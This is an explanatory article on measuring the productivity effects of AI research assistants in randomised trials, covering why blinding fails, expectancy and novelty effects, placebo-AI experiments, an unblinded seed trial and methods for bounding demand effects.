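# Novelty, learning and expectation effects in trials of AI research assistants

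## What these trials compare and why participants cannot be blinded

A trial of an AI research assistant compares people who do research or software work with an AI system to people who do the same kind of work without one. The assistant can be a chatbot, a code editor that proposes changes, or an agent that carries out a whole experiment from a short instruction. Such trials usually produce one number, such as a 20% cut in the time a task takes. It is hard to infer the tool's long-term value from that number, because participants always know whether they have the assistant. They may try harder with it, enjoy it because it is new, use it badly because they have had little practice, or have become worse at working without it. Most of the direct evidence on these problems comes from software developers, so applying it to AI researchers is an extrapolation.

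### Tasks, people and teams

A randomised trial assigns work by chance to be done with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, keen users would take the tool, sceptics would leave it, and people would favour it for the tasks that suit it. A difference in speed could then come mostly from the people or the tasks rather than the tool. With enough random assignments, both conditions have roughly the same mix of fast and slow people and of easy and hard tasks. The no-AI condition is the one in which the rules forbid AI.

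Trials can randomise tasks, people or teams. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised tasks. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from their own projects, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed. This design compares each developer's work with AI to their own work without it, which matters because programmers differ a great deal in speed and few are willing to take part. However, developers keep switching between conditions and carry habits and ideas from one into the other.

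When a trial randomises people, each participant either has the assistant throughout or goes without it, so nobody switches and each can settle into a way of working. However, the trial needs many more participants to average out the differences between them. Randomising whole teams makes sense where colleagues share code and review each other's work, because help given to one person then also reaches the others. But a laboratory has few teams, and a trial with ten teams has only ten units to randomise.

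The measured speedup is the difference in completion time or output that a trial records between the AI and no-AI conditions. For time, a common form is

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

If tasks take ten hours on average without AI and eight with it, S is −20%. That is the same as working 1.25 times as fast, so it helps to check whether a headline figure refers to time or speed. S compares tasks where AI is allowed with tasks where it is not, so a participant who may use AI but decides against it still counts on the AI side. The felt speedup, by contrast, is the speedup that participants say they had.

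### Why an AI company would want the number

Companies that build AI use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a possible feedback loop in which AI systems produce software improvements that make the next systems more capable, and those systems produce further improvements. These companies have reason to ask how much of their progress would have happened without these tools. Counting output does not answer this, since output also rises when a company hires people or buys more computing power. Benchmarks (standard test sets for AI systems) do not answer it either, because they mostly test the AI working alone, and Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how directly better scores turn into productivity given the frictions of a real workplace.

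One of the fourteen proposed metrics, "AI R&D Performance RCTs" (randomised controlled trials), compares humans alone, AI alone, and humans working with AI on the same kinds of research task. The organisers fix in advance how the humans and the AI may interact, for instance whether a person may redirect the AI halfway or take over part of the job. They report how well each group did and the gaps between groups. The AI-only group's performance is evidence about whether AI could replace the researcher, while the gap between humans alone and humans with AI shows how much an assistant adds. If the tasks include both safety research and research on making models more capable, the same trial can show whether AI is speeding up one more than the other.

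Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this as moderate, because skilled participants are expensive and someone has to design the collaboration rules and find matching tasks. They also list its limitations. The tasks may not resemble real research, and results can depend on details of the set-up. Human participants vary, so trials from different years are hard to compare. The gap depends on how expert the participants are, and on whether the tasks favour collaboration or work an AI can do alone.

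That list omits blinding and novelty, and its entries do not fully cover them. Expertise on the list means skill at the research, but two equally good researchers can differ by months of practice with the tool. Comparability over time refers to different people taking part in different years, but the same people also change as they get used to AI. Chan and colleagues mention a cheaper substitute, which is to ask researchers how much faster they think they are. This makes the problem worse because it replaces the measured speedup with researchers' impressions of it.

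### The lasting effect and what can hide it

The useful quantity for forecasting next year's research is a tool's lasting effect, meaning how much it changes a practised user's productivity after novelty has faded, compared with someone whose unaided skill is intact. The measured speedup can differ from this lasting effect for four reasons.

- An expectancy effect is a change in behaviour, reports or results that comes from believing that one has, or lacks, a helpful tool.
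- A novelty effect is a temporary change in use or effort that comes from a tool being new and fades with familiarity.
- The learning curve is the path by which performance with a tool changes as the user gains practice, and a short trial may catch people near its start.
- Skill atrophy is the decline of a person's unaided ability through disuse, which can make the no-AI condition slower than it would once have been.

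If blinding were possible here, it would control for expectation effects and probably much of the novelty effect, since both groups would believe they had the same new tool. It would not control for inexperience or lost skill.

### What blinding does

Blinding means keeping participants, assessors or analysts from knowing who received which treatment. In medicine it also covers providers, the doctors and nurses who deliver the treatment. The classic tool is the placebo, an inert pill that looks like the real one.

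Participants and providers can each distort a result. Participants who know they got the new drug may report feeling better because they think they should, and those who know they got nothing may drop out or look for help elsewhere. Providers may give extra attention to patients on the treatment they believe in. In an AI trial, the providers are the people who install the assistant, teach participants to use it and answer their questions, and a trainer who is keen on the tool can pass on that enthusiasm. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard term for these distortions, performance bias, which means systematic differences in the care people get or in how they behave.

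Assessors judge how a patient is doing or, in an AI trial, whether a piece of code is good and whether it is finished. If knowing which treatment was given affects their judgement, the result is detection bias. Analysts then choose which data to leave out and how to handle unfinished cases. An analyst who knows which data come from the AI group can repeatedly make choices that favour the AI, even without intending to cheat.

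Randomisation protects against none of this. It makes the groups alike at the moment of the coin flip, and these distortions set in afterwards.

### Why a sham assistant fails

A sham AI assistant cannot serve as a placebo the way a sugar pill does in a drug trial. A drug acts inside the body whether or not the patient pays attention, and nothing about the pill shows whether it is working. An AI assistant acts by producing something for the user to see, such as a function, an explanation of an error or a plan for an experiment, so removing that content would remove the treatment itself.

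The user then has to act on that content. A researcher reads the suggested code, runs it, and sees whether the failing test now passes. Within minutes, these routine checks would expose a sham assistant that returned plausible nonsense, especially to people who had used a real one. The sham would also bias the comparison, because time wasted on bad suggestions would slow that group down and make the real tool look more helpful than it is.

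A more convincing imitation of the assistant would still not work as a placebo. A weaker model that gives some useful answers might fool participants for longer, but it would be a smaller dose of the treatment, and the trial would no longer have a no-AI condition. Having a hidden human write the replies would turn the trial into a comparison of AI help with human help. Fake AI help can fool people in short laboratory tasks where the supposed AI produces nothing they can inspect, but research assistants produce output that participants can inspect.

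### A case where it worked

Some trials can use a sham AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection systems analyze the video and raise an alert when they detect something. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of one such system at a hospital in Sichuan between September 2018 and January 2019. Half of the patients were assigned to a sham system. The output appeared on a second monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported the alerts. Neither the patient nor the endoscopist knew which system was running. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 34% of 484 patients with the real system and 28% of 478 with the sham (odds ratio 1.36,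 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

Several features of the job made blinding possible. The endoscopist steers the camera and examines the tissue in the same way with or without the system, which only suggests where to look. A person relayed the suggestions, so the endoscopist could not tell from the screen which system was in use. Silence was also believable, because a genuine system often has little to report. *The single-monitor trial* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a related trial by much the same group, found polyps in only 47% of the patients examined with the system, and persistent false alarms averaged 0.074 per procedure. A whole procedure in that trial took about 13 minutes, which leaves little time for the endoscopist to become suspicious. If a research assistant stayed silent for 13 minutes after a question, everyone would know it was broken.

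The trial by Liu and colleagues also gives a rough idea of what happens without blinding. The alerts appeared as a blue box on the main screen, with a sound, and the endoscopists knew which patients had the system. Adenoma detection was 29.0% with it and 20.9% without, an odds ratio of 1.55 (1.12 to 2.14). That is a larger gain than in the blinded trial, but the intervals overlap heavily, and moving the alerts to the main screen may have helped by itself. Liu and colleagues thought that knowing when the system was in use might stir a "competitive spirit" in the endoscopists, or make them relax and rely on it, so the estimate could be slightly too high or too low.

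*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, and several of the systems raise detection. Even in this field, trials since Wang and colleagues' have often left the doctor unblinded. The report of the EAGLE trial, *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, describes blinding the endoscopist as unfeasible because the system is interactive. An unblinded trial does not necessarily favour the tool. Endoscopists also knew the assignment in a German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, but the AI gave experienced specialists no measurable advantage, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*.

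### What can still be masked

*Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review, argues that trials of non-drug treatments use blinding too little, and that simple measures often make it feasible. This applies only partly to AI trials, because participants will know whether they are using the assistant. Other people involved in the trial can still be blinded, and some facts can be kept from participants for a while.

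The graders are the obvious people to blind first. In the colonoscopy trials, pathologists examined the tissue without knowing how the doctor had found it. EAGLE did this, as did a twelve-hospital English trial reported by MDedge, a medical news site. Blinding the graders protects against detection bias, and it works well in these trials because tissue looks the same however it was found.

Code and research reports more readily reveal whether AI was used. AI-written work tends to have recognisable features, such as comments that restate the line below them, error handling for cases that cannot arise, tidy headings and the same few phrases. A grader who notices these features may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the work is AI-written, and may mark it down for that reason or overrate it because it is polished. This can also bias time measurements. If timing ends when a reviewer accepts the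 work, a lenient reviewer shortens the measured time.

Organisers can run all submissions through the same formatter and remove comments and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to each change), or they can score the code with hidden tests whose results do not depend on style. Good comments are part of good work, however, and graders cannot give credit for them once they are removed. It also helps to ask graders to guess which condition each submission came from. With equal numbers of submissions from each condition, blind graders should be right about half the time, and if they are right 80% of the time, they can tell the conditions apart. This may not be a fault in the blinding, because graders can recognise AI work by its quality if it really is better or worse.

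Analysts are easier to blind than participants. They can work with conditions labelled A and B until they have settled the exclusions and the statistical model, or they can have no access to the data until the end, as the EAGLE statistician did. In an AI trial, this keeps knowledge of the conditions from influencing how analysts treat abandoned tasks, extreme completion times and hours spent waiting for an agent to finish. Anything that identifies the condition also has to be removed from the supporting data, including AI requests in usage logs.

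A trial can conceal the assignment until the work begins. Before randomly assigning each task to a condition, Becker and colleagues had developers define it and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. Because the developers did not yet know the condition, they could not pick easier work for the AI side or trim a task to fit it. The assignment also could not influence their forecasts, which serve as a measure of each task's difficulty and a record of what the developers expected.

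Organisers can also hide the hypothesis from participants, for example by telling them that the study is about working habits. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) distinguished this from blinding and excluded trials that hid only the hypothesis. Participants who don't know the hypothesis still know whether they have the assistant, and in AI trials most could guess the hypothesis anyway.

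Finally, a trial can hide which of two model versions a user has by running both behind the same interface. Both groups know they have AI, so the effects of that knowledge should be about equal and cancel out. Hiding the version protects against bias from excitement over a new release or disappointment at being stuck with the old one. Users can still work out which version they have if the two differ noticeably in speed or tone.

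The larger drawback is that such a trial measures only the difference between the two versions. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI, eight with the old version and seven with the new. The masked trial would compare seven hours with eight and show a cut of 12.5%. The full effect of the new version is a cut of 30%, but the trial does not measure the step from ten hours to eight, which accounts for most of that cut. Masked comparisons of older and weaker versions, continued down to a model that is no help at all, would not fully solve this. At some point users would notice that the assistant had become useless, and from then on they would behave like people without one.

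### How much missing blinding changes results in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to put a number on all this, and their two most useful studies disagree.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for trials that had randomised patients into a blinded part and an otherwise identical unblinded part. They found twelve, with 3,869 patients. Ten were acupuncture trials with three groups: real needling, fake needling that patients believed was another genuine kind, and no treatment. The comparison of real with fake needling is blinded, and the comparison of real needling with no treatment is unblinded. The difference between the two results is how much better patients do with fake needling than with no treatment.

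On outcomes that patients reported themselves, such as pain, the unblinded comparisons exaggerated the benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.71). A standard deviation is the usual spread of scores between patients. A treatment with a true effect of 0.5 would therefore appear more than twice as effective as it was. The exaggeration ranged from 0.12 to 1.06. In the two trials that did not involve acupuncture, one of echinacea for colds and one of distant healing, it averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suspected that patients in those two trials had expected less from treatment. They were sceptical of applying any fixed correction to unblinded trials.

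Moustgaard and colleagues covered far more trials, drawing on 142 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials on the same question) that included 1,153 trials. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded trials by the one from the blinded trials, so a ratio below 1 means the unblinded trials looked more favourable. The ratio was 0.91 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 1.34) for unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes, 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, and 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) for unblinded providers, judged by the clinical decisions they made. They found no evidence of an average difference between blinded and unblinded trials.

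Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The interval for patients is wide, but 0.56 standard deviations corresponds to a ratio of about 0.36 on the usual conversion between the two scales, which is far outside it. The 0.17 from the trials without acupuncture converts to about 0.73, which is well inside. The kind of treatment therefore probably explains a good deal, since acupuncture involves repeated close contact with a practitioner and raises high hopes. Method also matters, because Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials with one another, and blinded trials can differ from unblinded ones in other respects. Their main analysis also counted trials of unclear status as unblinded, which would blur a real difference. They named confounding, misclassification and imprecision as possible reasons for their result, and still advised keeping blinding as a safeguard.

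Other reviews have not settled the question. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) calls the evidence inconsistent. A survey of such studies, *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies demonstrate*, supports the case for bias, but only for some outcomes. It concludes that unblinded patients probably inflate the outcomes they report themselves, and that unblinded assessors inflate subjective ones.

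That restriction is the most useful part for AI trials, because the felt speedup is self-reported by people who know their condition, and the medical evidence of bias is strongest for outcomes of this kind. Completion time should be less prone to this bias. In one of the acupuncture trials, a blinded observer timed 560 arthritis patients as they got up and walked, and lack of patient blinding made almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.22 in one direction to 0.18 in the other). But this is only one trial of a test that takes seconds, and a programmer has far more room to speed up or slow down over an afternoon. Where participants log their own hours, as they did for Becker and colleagues, completion time is also partly self-reported.

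In the trials lasting more than two weeks that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of patients dropped out of the unblinded control groups, against 4% of the blinded ones. Patients who knew they were getting no treatment also turned more often to other treatments. Similarly, a developer in an AI trial might abandon the no-AI tasks or secretly use a chatbot. Abandoned tasks can push the estimate either way, depending on which tasks are abandoned. Secret use of AI makes the two conditions more alike and would normally shrink the measured difference.

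The effects of knowing one's condition may not need correcting in the AI condition, but the argument for leaving them in does not extend to the no-AI condition. Hróbjartsson and colleagues distinguish trials that try to isolate an active ingredient from trials that test a whole package as people will use it, and in the second kind a placebo effect may count as part of the benefit. Researchers at an AI company will always know that they have AI. If that knowledge makes them work better for years, it is part of the lasting effect, and a perfectly blinded trial would miss it. In the no-AI condition, participants know that random assignment has taken away a tool they would otherwise have used, which hardly anyone experiences outside a trial. This could easily cause what *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* defines as performance bias, a change in behaviour that differs between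 the trial and real-world use.

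## How expecting help changes effort and results

When participants know that they have an AI assistant, or have lost it, this can change a trial's result in four ways. People with the assistant may work harder or less hard. They may use it on tasks where it slows them down. People without it may become discouraged, or try harder to make up for its absence. Participants may also give the answers they think the organisers want. Some of these effects raise the measured speedup and others lower it.

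The table assumes that the true times are those in the earlier example, ten hours without AI and eight with it (S = −20%). It shows the value of S that a trial would record if one route shifted one of the times by an hour, or by half an hour in the last row.

| Route | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | −20% |
| More effort with AI | 7 | 10 | −30% |
| Less effort with AI | 9 | 10 | −10% |
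| Overuse of AI | 9 | 10 | −10% |
| Discouragement without AI | 8 | 11 | −27% |
| Extra striving without AI | 8 | 9 | −11% |
| Hours with AI under-reported to please | 7.5 | 10 | −25% |

Expecting help from an AI tool can raise or lower effort. A developer who expects the tool to pay off may plan the task more carefully and work without breaks. One who expects it to do most of the work may put in less effort. One developer told Becker and colleagues that he spent time on Twitter while the AI was generating code, and the study's screen recordings showed a somewhat larger share of idle time on tasks where AI was allowed.

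Overusing AI lowers the measured speedup, and enough overuse turns it into a slowdown. Developers who overuse AI because they wrongly believe it saves time will do the same at work, so they will keep losing time after the trial until they learn better. The loss ends with the trial if they use AI more than usual only because the study is about AI.

The measured speedup from AI will be too large if people working without it get discouraged, and too small if they try harder than usual. Economists call the extra effort the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A subtler version can arise when the same person works both with and without AI. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they had saved the no-AI tasks for when they had the most energy, AI would have looked slower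 than it was. No developer reported doing this, but the trial could not rule it out.

Participants who answer to please the researchers overstate how much AI sped them up. Their wish to please affects the measured speedup only where they log their own hours or decide when a task is finished. Becker and colleagues found a 19% slowdown with AI from the developers' own logs and a 25% slowdown from the length of their screen recordings. The logs may have been slightly biased in AI's favor, but in a trial this small a gap of six points could easily be noise.

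### Experiments with AI that did not exist

Some researchers in human-computer interaction have isolated the effect of belief by telling participants they have AI help when they don't. Any systematic difference from the no-AI condition then has to come from what participants believe.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) used word puzzles in which people had 45 seconds to click jumbled letters in the order that spelled an English word. For a first experiment, they recruited 369 people online and analysed data from 255. They told one group that nothing would adapt the puzzles to them, a second that the difficulty would follow their errors, and a third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and choose puzzles accordingly. All three groups actually got the same 20 puzzles in random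 order. Expectations of performance were higher in the error-based group than in the no-help group, but not significantly higher in the webcam group. The no-help and error-based groups each solved 71% of the puzzles and the webcam group solved 68%, which was not a significant difference.

In a second experiment, with 100 new recruits (75 analysed), each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without. They expected to solve about three more with it (24.4 against 21.1). Afterwards they still thought it had helped, although they had solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without.

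However, Kosch and colleagues found correlations that they take as partial support for an effect of belief on performance. In the second experiment, people who expected more from the AI also gained more from its supposed presence (a correlation of 0.28). In the first, expectations correlated with puzzles solved at 0.40 in the webcam group, but only at 0.12 among people who knew they had no help. This support is weak because the experimenters did not assign individual expectations at random. People who found the practice puzzles easy, for instance, may have expected more and also done better. The experimenters did randomly assign the description of the system, and it had no detectable effect on the number of puzzles solved.

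Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a tiny difference in performance. They tested 66 people on a task in which a letter flashed for a twentieth of a second and the participant chose which of two letters it had been. Each person did 400 trials in about 17 minutes. In half of the trials, a supposed AI adjusted the pace to the participant's stress, which electrodes on the fingers appeared to measure. One group read that the AI had improved performance in the past, and the other read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

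With the sham AI switched on, people responded in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 with it off, and got 90.1% right, compared with 89.4%. How the AI was described made no difference to either figure. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. The fit suggested that people gathered evidence faster with the sham AI and required slightly more of it before answering.

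This result calls for caution. The 7-millisecond difference is about 1%, and practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first half of the session and the second. The standardised effect on speed was 0.12, which a simple comparison of each person's two averages would not distinguish from chance with the 58 people included in the performance analysis. The gain also did not depend on whether people said they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it. But Kloft and colleagues asked about belief after revealing the deception, when some people may have been reluctant to admit that it had worked.

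The finding about descriptions seems more robust. Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 95 more people online and asked only what they expected. Even people who first had to pass a comprehension test on the description still expected, on average, to be faster with the AI, though their forecasts of how many answers they would get right dropped to neutral. Telling participants that a tool may not help is therefore unlikely to remove their expectations, at least when the tool is called AI.

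In the most recent of these studies, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students each made 675 mouse clicks, moving back and forth between targets of different widths and distances. Under Fitts' law, on which the task is based, the time to reach a target rises with log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Students used the same ordinary mouse throughout. In one condition they believed that a predictive AI was smoothing the cursor's path, and in another that an AI was adjusting it using body signals from a sensor under the left hand. The experimenters staged a small connection error to make the set-up convincing.

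On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.6 with the plain mouse to 5.6 with either sham AI. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the shams. Error rates and ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably. In interviews, though, students called the predictive mouse smoother and faster, and a few complained that it made them overshoot.

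All three studies easily raised people's expectations, although not in every group. Their estimates of the effect on performance range from zero to about 1%. The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because von Felten and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect and would probably have missed a 1% effect.

That 1% is a poor guide to research work. Each response took between a fraction of a second and 45 seconds, and the tasks lasted well under an hour. Participants had no approach to choose, no reason to put the work off and little effort to hold back. The assistant produced nothing, so they could not overuse it. A developer with a two-hour task can take a break, polish the code, abandon an approach or persist with it, and an AI researcher with a two-week experiment has more freedom still. We have to look outside computing to see how expectations affect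 people with that much freedom.

### Seeds that farmers could not tell apart

Farmers decide over several months how much land, labour and fertiliser to give a crop. *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (Bulte, Beekman and colleagues, 2014) describes two trials run side by side in Tanzania in 2011, in which 583 households in four groups received cowpea seed. In the open trial, farmers knew whether they had a modern variety or the traditional one. In the double-blind trial, neither the farmers nor the staff who handed out the seed knew. The two kinds looked alike, and since the modern seed came dusted with a purple fungicide, the team dusted the traditional seed too. When they received the seed, 96% of farmers in the blind trial said they did not know which kind it was.

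In the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, the economist Berk Özler reports harvests from a 2012 draft. In the open trial, farmers with modern seed harvested 9.9 kg and those with traditional seed 7.2 kg. Researchers who ran only this unblinded trial would have credited the modern seed with a gain of more than a third. In the blind trial, where farmers could not tell the seeds apart, the modern seed did hardly better than the traditional seed, at 9.9 kg against 9.4 kg. Nearly all of the open trial's effect therefore came from the poor harvests of farmers who knew they had traditional seed.

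Those farmers had planted their seed on smaller plots, but Bulte and colleagues found that this explained only a small part of the gap. They attributed the rest to effort that their surveys did not measure. The same problem could arise in an AI trial. A farmer who gives less land to inferior seed is behaving sensibly, and so is a developer who leaves the no-AI task for the end of the day, when they are tired. Both can influence the result without trying to.

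Özler objected that the analysis left out more than half of the households, because they never planted the seed or their crop failed. Farmers unsure of what they had been given might be less likely to plant it, so leaving them out could remove the differences in effort that the trial was meant to detect. Özler counted these households as harvesting zero, assuming 150 households per group. The averages became 4.6 kg for modern seed and 3.52 kg for traditional seed in the open trial, and 4.2 kg and 3.51 kg in the blind trial. Counted this way, knowing that the seed was traditional made almost no difference. Özler also suspected that farmers took purple powder as a sign of modern seed, which would make the blind trial less neutral than it looked.

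The published article still attributes the open trial's entire effect to effort. Özler's recalculation makes the size of the effort effect very uncertain, though effort may still have mattered, since the open trial's gain from modern seed is still larger than the blind trial's (1.1 kg against 0.7 kg). For AI trials, the lesson about missing data is at least as useful as the one about effort, because an abandoned programming task has no obvious completion time, whereas an unplanted seed has an obvious harvest of zero.

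### Separating effort from the tool

The seed trial used a model that economists had developed for exactly this problem. In *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg, 2012), the starting point is that results depend on effort which the organisers cannot see, and which participants choose according to what they expect. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, write the outcome Y as

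Y = α + τE_T + b(p)E_B + τb(p)E_I + U.

Here α is the baseline result, and τ is 1 for people who have the treatment and 0 for people who do not. b(p) is how much people change their behaviour when they believe they have the treatment with probability p, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. E_T is the effect of the treatment alone, and E_B is the effect of the changed behaviour alone. E_I is the interaction, the extra benefit when the two occur together. U is everything else and averages zero.

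A trial can easily miss an interaction between a treatment and patients' behavior. Chassang and colleagues imagine an antidepressant that works only by making social occasions less frightening, so it helps only patients who go out more. In a blind trial where patients have a 50% chance of getting the drug, they may not think it worth going out, and if they don't, the drug will look useless.

The organisers run two blind trials at once to separate the three effects. They randomly assign people to a low or high chance of treatment, tell them the true chance, and then hold the treatment lottery as usual. People with a high chance change their behaviour more, whether or not they get the treatment. This produces four groups in which treatment and effort vary separately.

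Suppose an AI company has a scheduling system that speeds up experiments on its computing cluster, and the company can hide from each researcher whether the system is running for them. Researchers who think it is on prepare more experiments. The baseline is 10 finished experiments a week, with E_T = 1, E_B = 2 and E_I = 3. For simplicity, assume that researchers with a low chance of having the system on behave as if it were off (b = 0), and those with a high chance behave as if it were certainly on (b = 1).

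| | System off | System on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the odds are low | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Told the odds are high | 12 | 16 | 4 |

The difference in the first row, 1, is the effect of the system alone. The difference between the two groups with the system off, 12 − 10 = 2, is the effect of effort alone. The interaction is the difference in the second row minus the difference in the first, 4 − 1 = 3.

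An ordinary open trial would compare 16 experiments with 10, giving a gain of 6. Chassang and colleagues would put the system's value at 4, the sum of E_T and E_I, because researchers could have made the extra effort without it. A standard blind trial with even odds, and effort at its midpoint (b = 0.5), would give 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Bulte and colleagues therefore treat the open trial as an upper bound and the blind trial as a lower one, provided that extra effort helps both by itself and in combination with the treatment. If the stated odds moved b only between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of between 0 and 1, the same system would appear to have an effect of 1.75 alone, an effort effect of 1 and an interaction of 1.5.

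At the time, nobody had run such a trial of a drug, so Chassang and colleagues applied the method to six existing antidepressant trials in which the chance of getting the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. Fewer patients dropped out of the trials with better odds, even among those on placebo, which suggests that the odds changed behaviour. For paroxetine, they found an interaction between drug and behaviour of 3.4 points on a depression scale (standard error 1.6), and no effect of either alone. For imipramine, changed behaviour alone had an effect of 5.1 points (standard error 1.3), and there was no interaction. These results are only suggestive, as Chassang and colleagues acknowledge, because there were only three trials per drug and patients may have differed between trials in other ways.

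The method cannot separate the three effects once participants know their assignment. Then p is 0 or 1, so participants without the tool always make low effort and those with it always make full effort. Only two of the four groups in the table remain, those with 10 and 16 experiments, and any division of the difference of 6 among the three effects fits them equally well. Organisers could still announce different odds and reveal the assignment late, but the odds would then affect only what people do before the reveal, such as choosing tasks or preparing data.

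Organisers can get part of the information back. In a selective trial, they ask people how much they would pay for the treatment and give higher bidders a better chance of getting it, and they can do this openly. The bids show who expects a lot from the tool. However, people may bid high because they plan to work hard with it or because they have rightly judged that it suits their work. Organisers could also vary expectations directly, for instance by showing a random half of participants true reports of the tool's successes and the other half true reports of its failures. That works only if the reports change what people expect, and Kloft and colleagues' participants still expected to be faster after reading that the AI made people worse.

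### Overuse and forecasts in METR's trials

METR, the research organisation that ran Becker and colleagues' trial, checked whether the trial itself made developers overuse AI. It told developers to use AI as much or as little as they thought would make them most productive. Afterwards, each developer said whether they had used AI as normal, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. If the trial had caused overuse, the developers who used AI as normal should have been slowed down less than the rest.

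Becker and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. In the text they report no clear effect, and in their summary of the evidence they call the slowdown similar in the groups, but in the chart caption they write that experimenters and heavy users slowed down more. Several developers also said that being in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI unproductively. The study had only 16 developers, who sorted themselves into groups from memory, so the data cannot show whether the slowdown differed between groups. The trial probably caused occasional overuse, but how much is unknown.

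Becker and colleagues put more weight on overuse caused by honest over-optimism. They reason that developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it and been no worse off. The slowdown therefore suggests that they did not notice. The result also limits how much extra speed one can attribute to expectancy. The developers expected AI to save a lot of time but took 19% longer with it, so any extra effort their optimism inspired did not make up for the time they lost.

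In METR's second trial, in late 2025, developers also forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before it was assigned to either condition. A re-analysis of the released data split the tasks by these forecasts. The estimated speedup was about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and about 5% on the rest.

One explanation for why high forecasts go with large differences between the conditions is that developers know their own projects and can tell which tasks suit the AI. But expectancy effects would produce the same pattern. A developer who has just forecast that AI would save two hours may work with more energy if the coin flip allows AI and with less if it does not. Random assignment cannot separate these explanations, because each task keeps the same forecast in either condition, and the same person makes the forecast and does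 the work.

Forecasts from a colleague who knows the project but will not do the task would help separate foresight from expectancy. If the colleague can also predict where AI saves time, that points to foresight. If only the developer's own forecast predicts it, expectancy becomes more plausible, although the developer may simply know more than the colleague. In the early-2025 trial, forecasts tracked how long tasks took fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, but got the direction of AI's average effect wrong. Evidently, someone can judge the size of a task well and still misjudge how much AI will help with it.

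The contrast between 12% and 5% is also shaky. The analyst chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, to favour larger speedups, and gave no measure of uncertainty. A predicted saving of an hour is possible only on tasks forecast to take longer than an hour, so the split partly separates long tasks from short ones. AI might help more with long tasks regardless of what people expect.

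### Bounding answers given to please

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) describes a practical test for answers meant to please the organisers. The experimenters deliberately create this pressure by telling one random group that they hope for or expect a high answer, and another that they hope for or expect a low one. If these hints are at least as strong as any participants would have picked up by themselves, the average answer participants would give without any wish to please should lie between the two groups' averages.

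In an AI trial, organisers could wait until the work is done, tell some developers that they expect a large speedup and others that they expect a small one, and then ask how much faster the tool made them. Suppose the first group reports 25% on average and the second reports 15%. The average speedup developers would report if they had no wish to please the organisers would then lie between 15% and 25%. If the groups had reported 35% and 5%, the question would be close to useless. Organisers could also give these hints before the work starts to see whether they change completion times.

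De Quidt and colleagues ran seven pre-registered experiments with around 19,000 participants. Across 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, so typical effects of this kind are probably modest. But sensitivity varied with the task, the pool of participants and whether real money was at stake.

The method is hard to apply to staff who judge their own company's product, because the deliberate hint must be stronger than the pressure they already feel. An anonymous participant in an online game has little idea what the experimenter wants and little reason to care. An employee of an AI company knows that the company sells the tool, may own shares in it, may have colleagues who trained it, and can guess that a favourable number might end up in a public report. One sentence saying that the organisers expect a small speedup is unlikely to outweigh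 that pressure, and staff may not believe it when it comes from their employer. Both groups would then give inflated answers, and the bounds would be narrow but too high. Researchers can also feel pressure to understate the speedup if they suspect that a high figure will bring higher targets or fewer jobs.

Even perfect bounds would account only for answers that people slant on purpose or half on purpose. An employee who sincerely believes in the product will give the same answer whatever the organisers seem to want, and that answer can still be wrong.

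## The gap between felt and measured speedup

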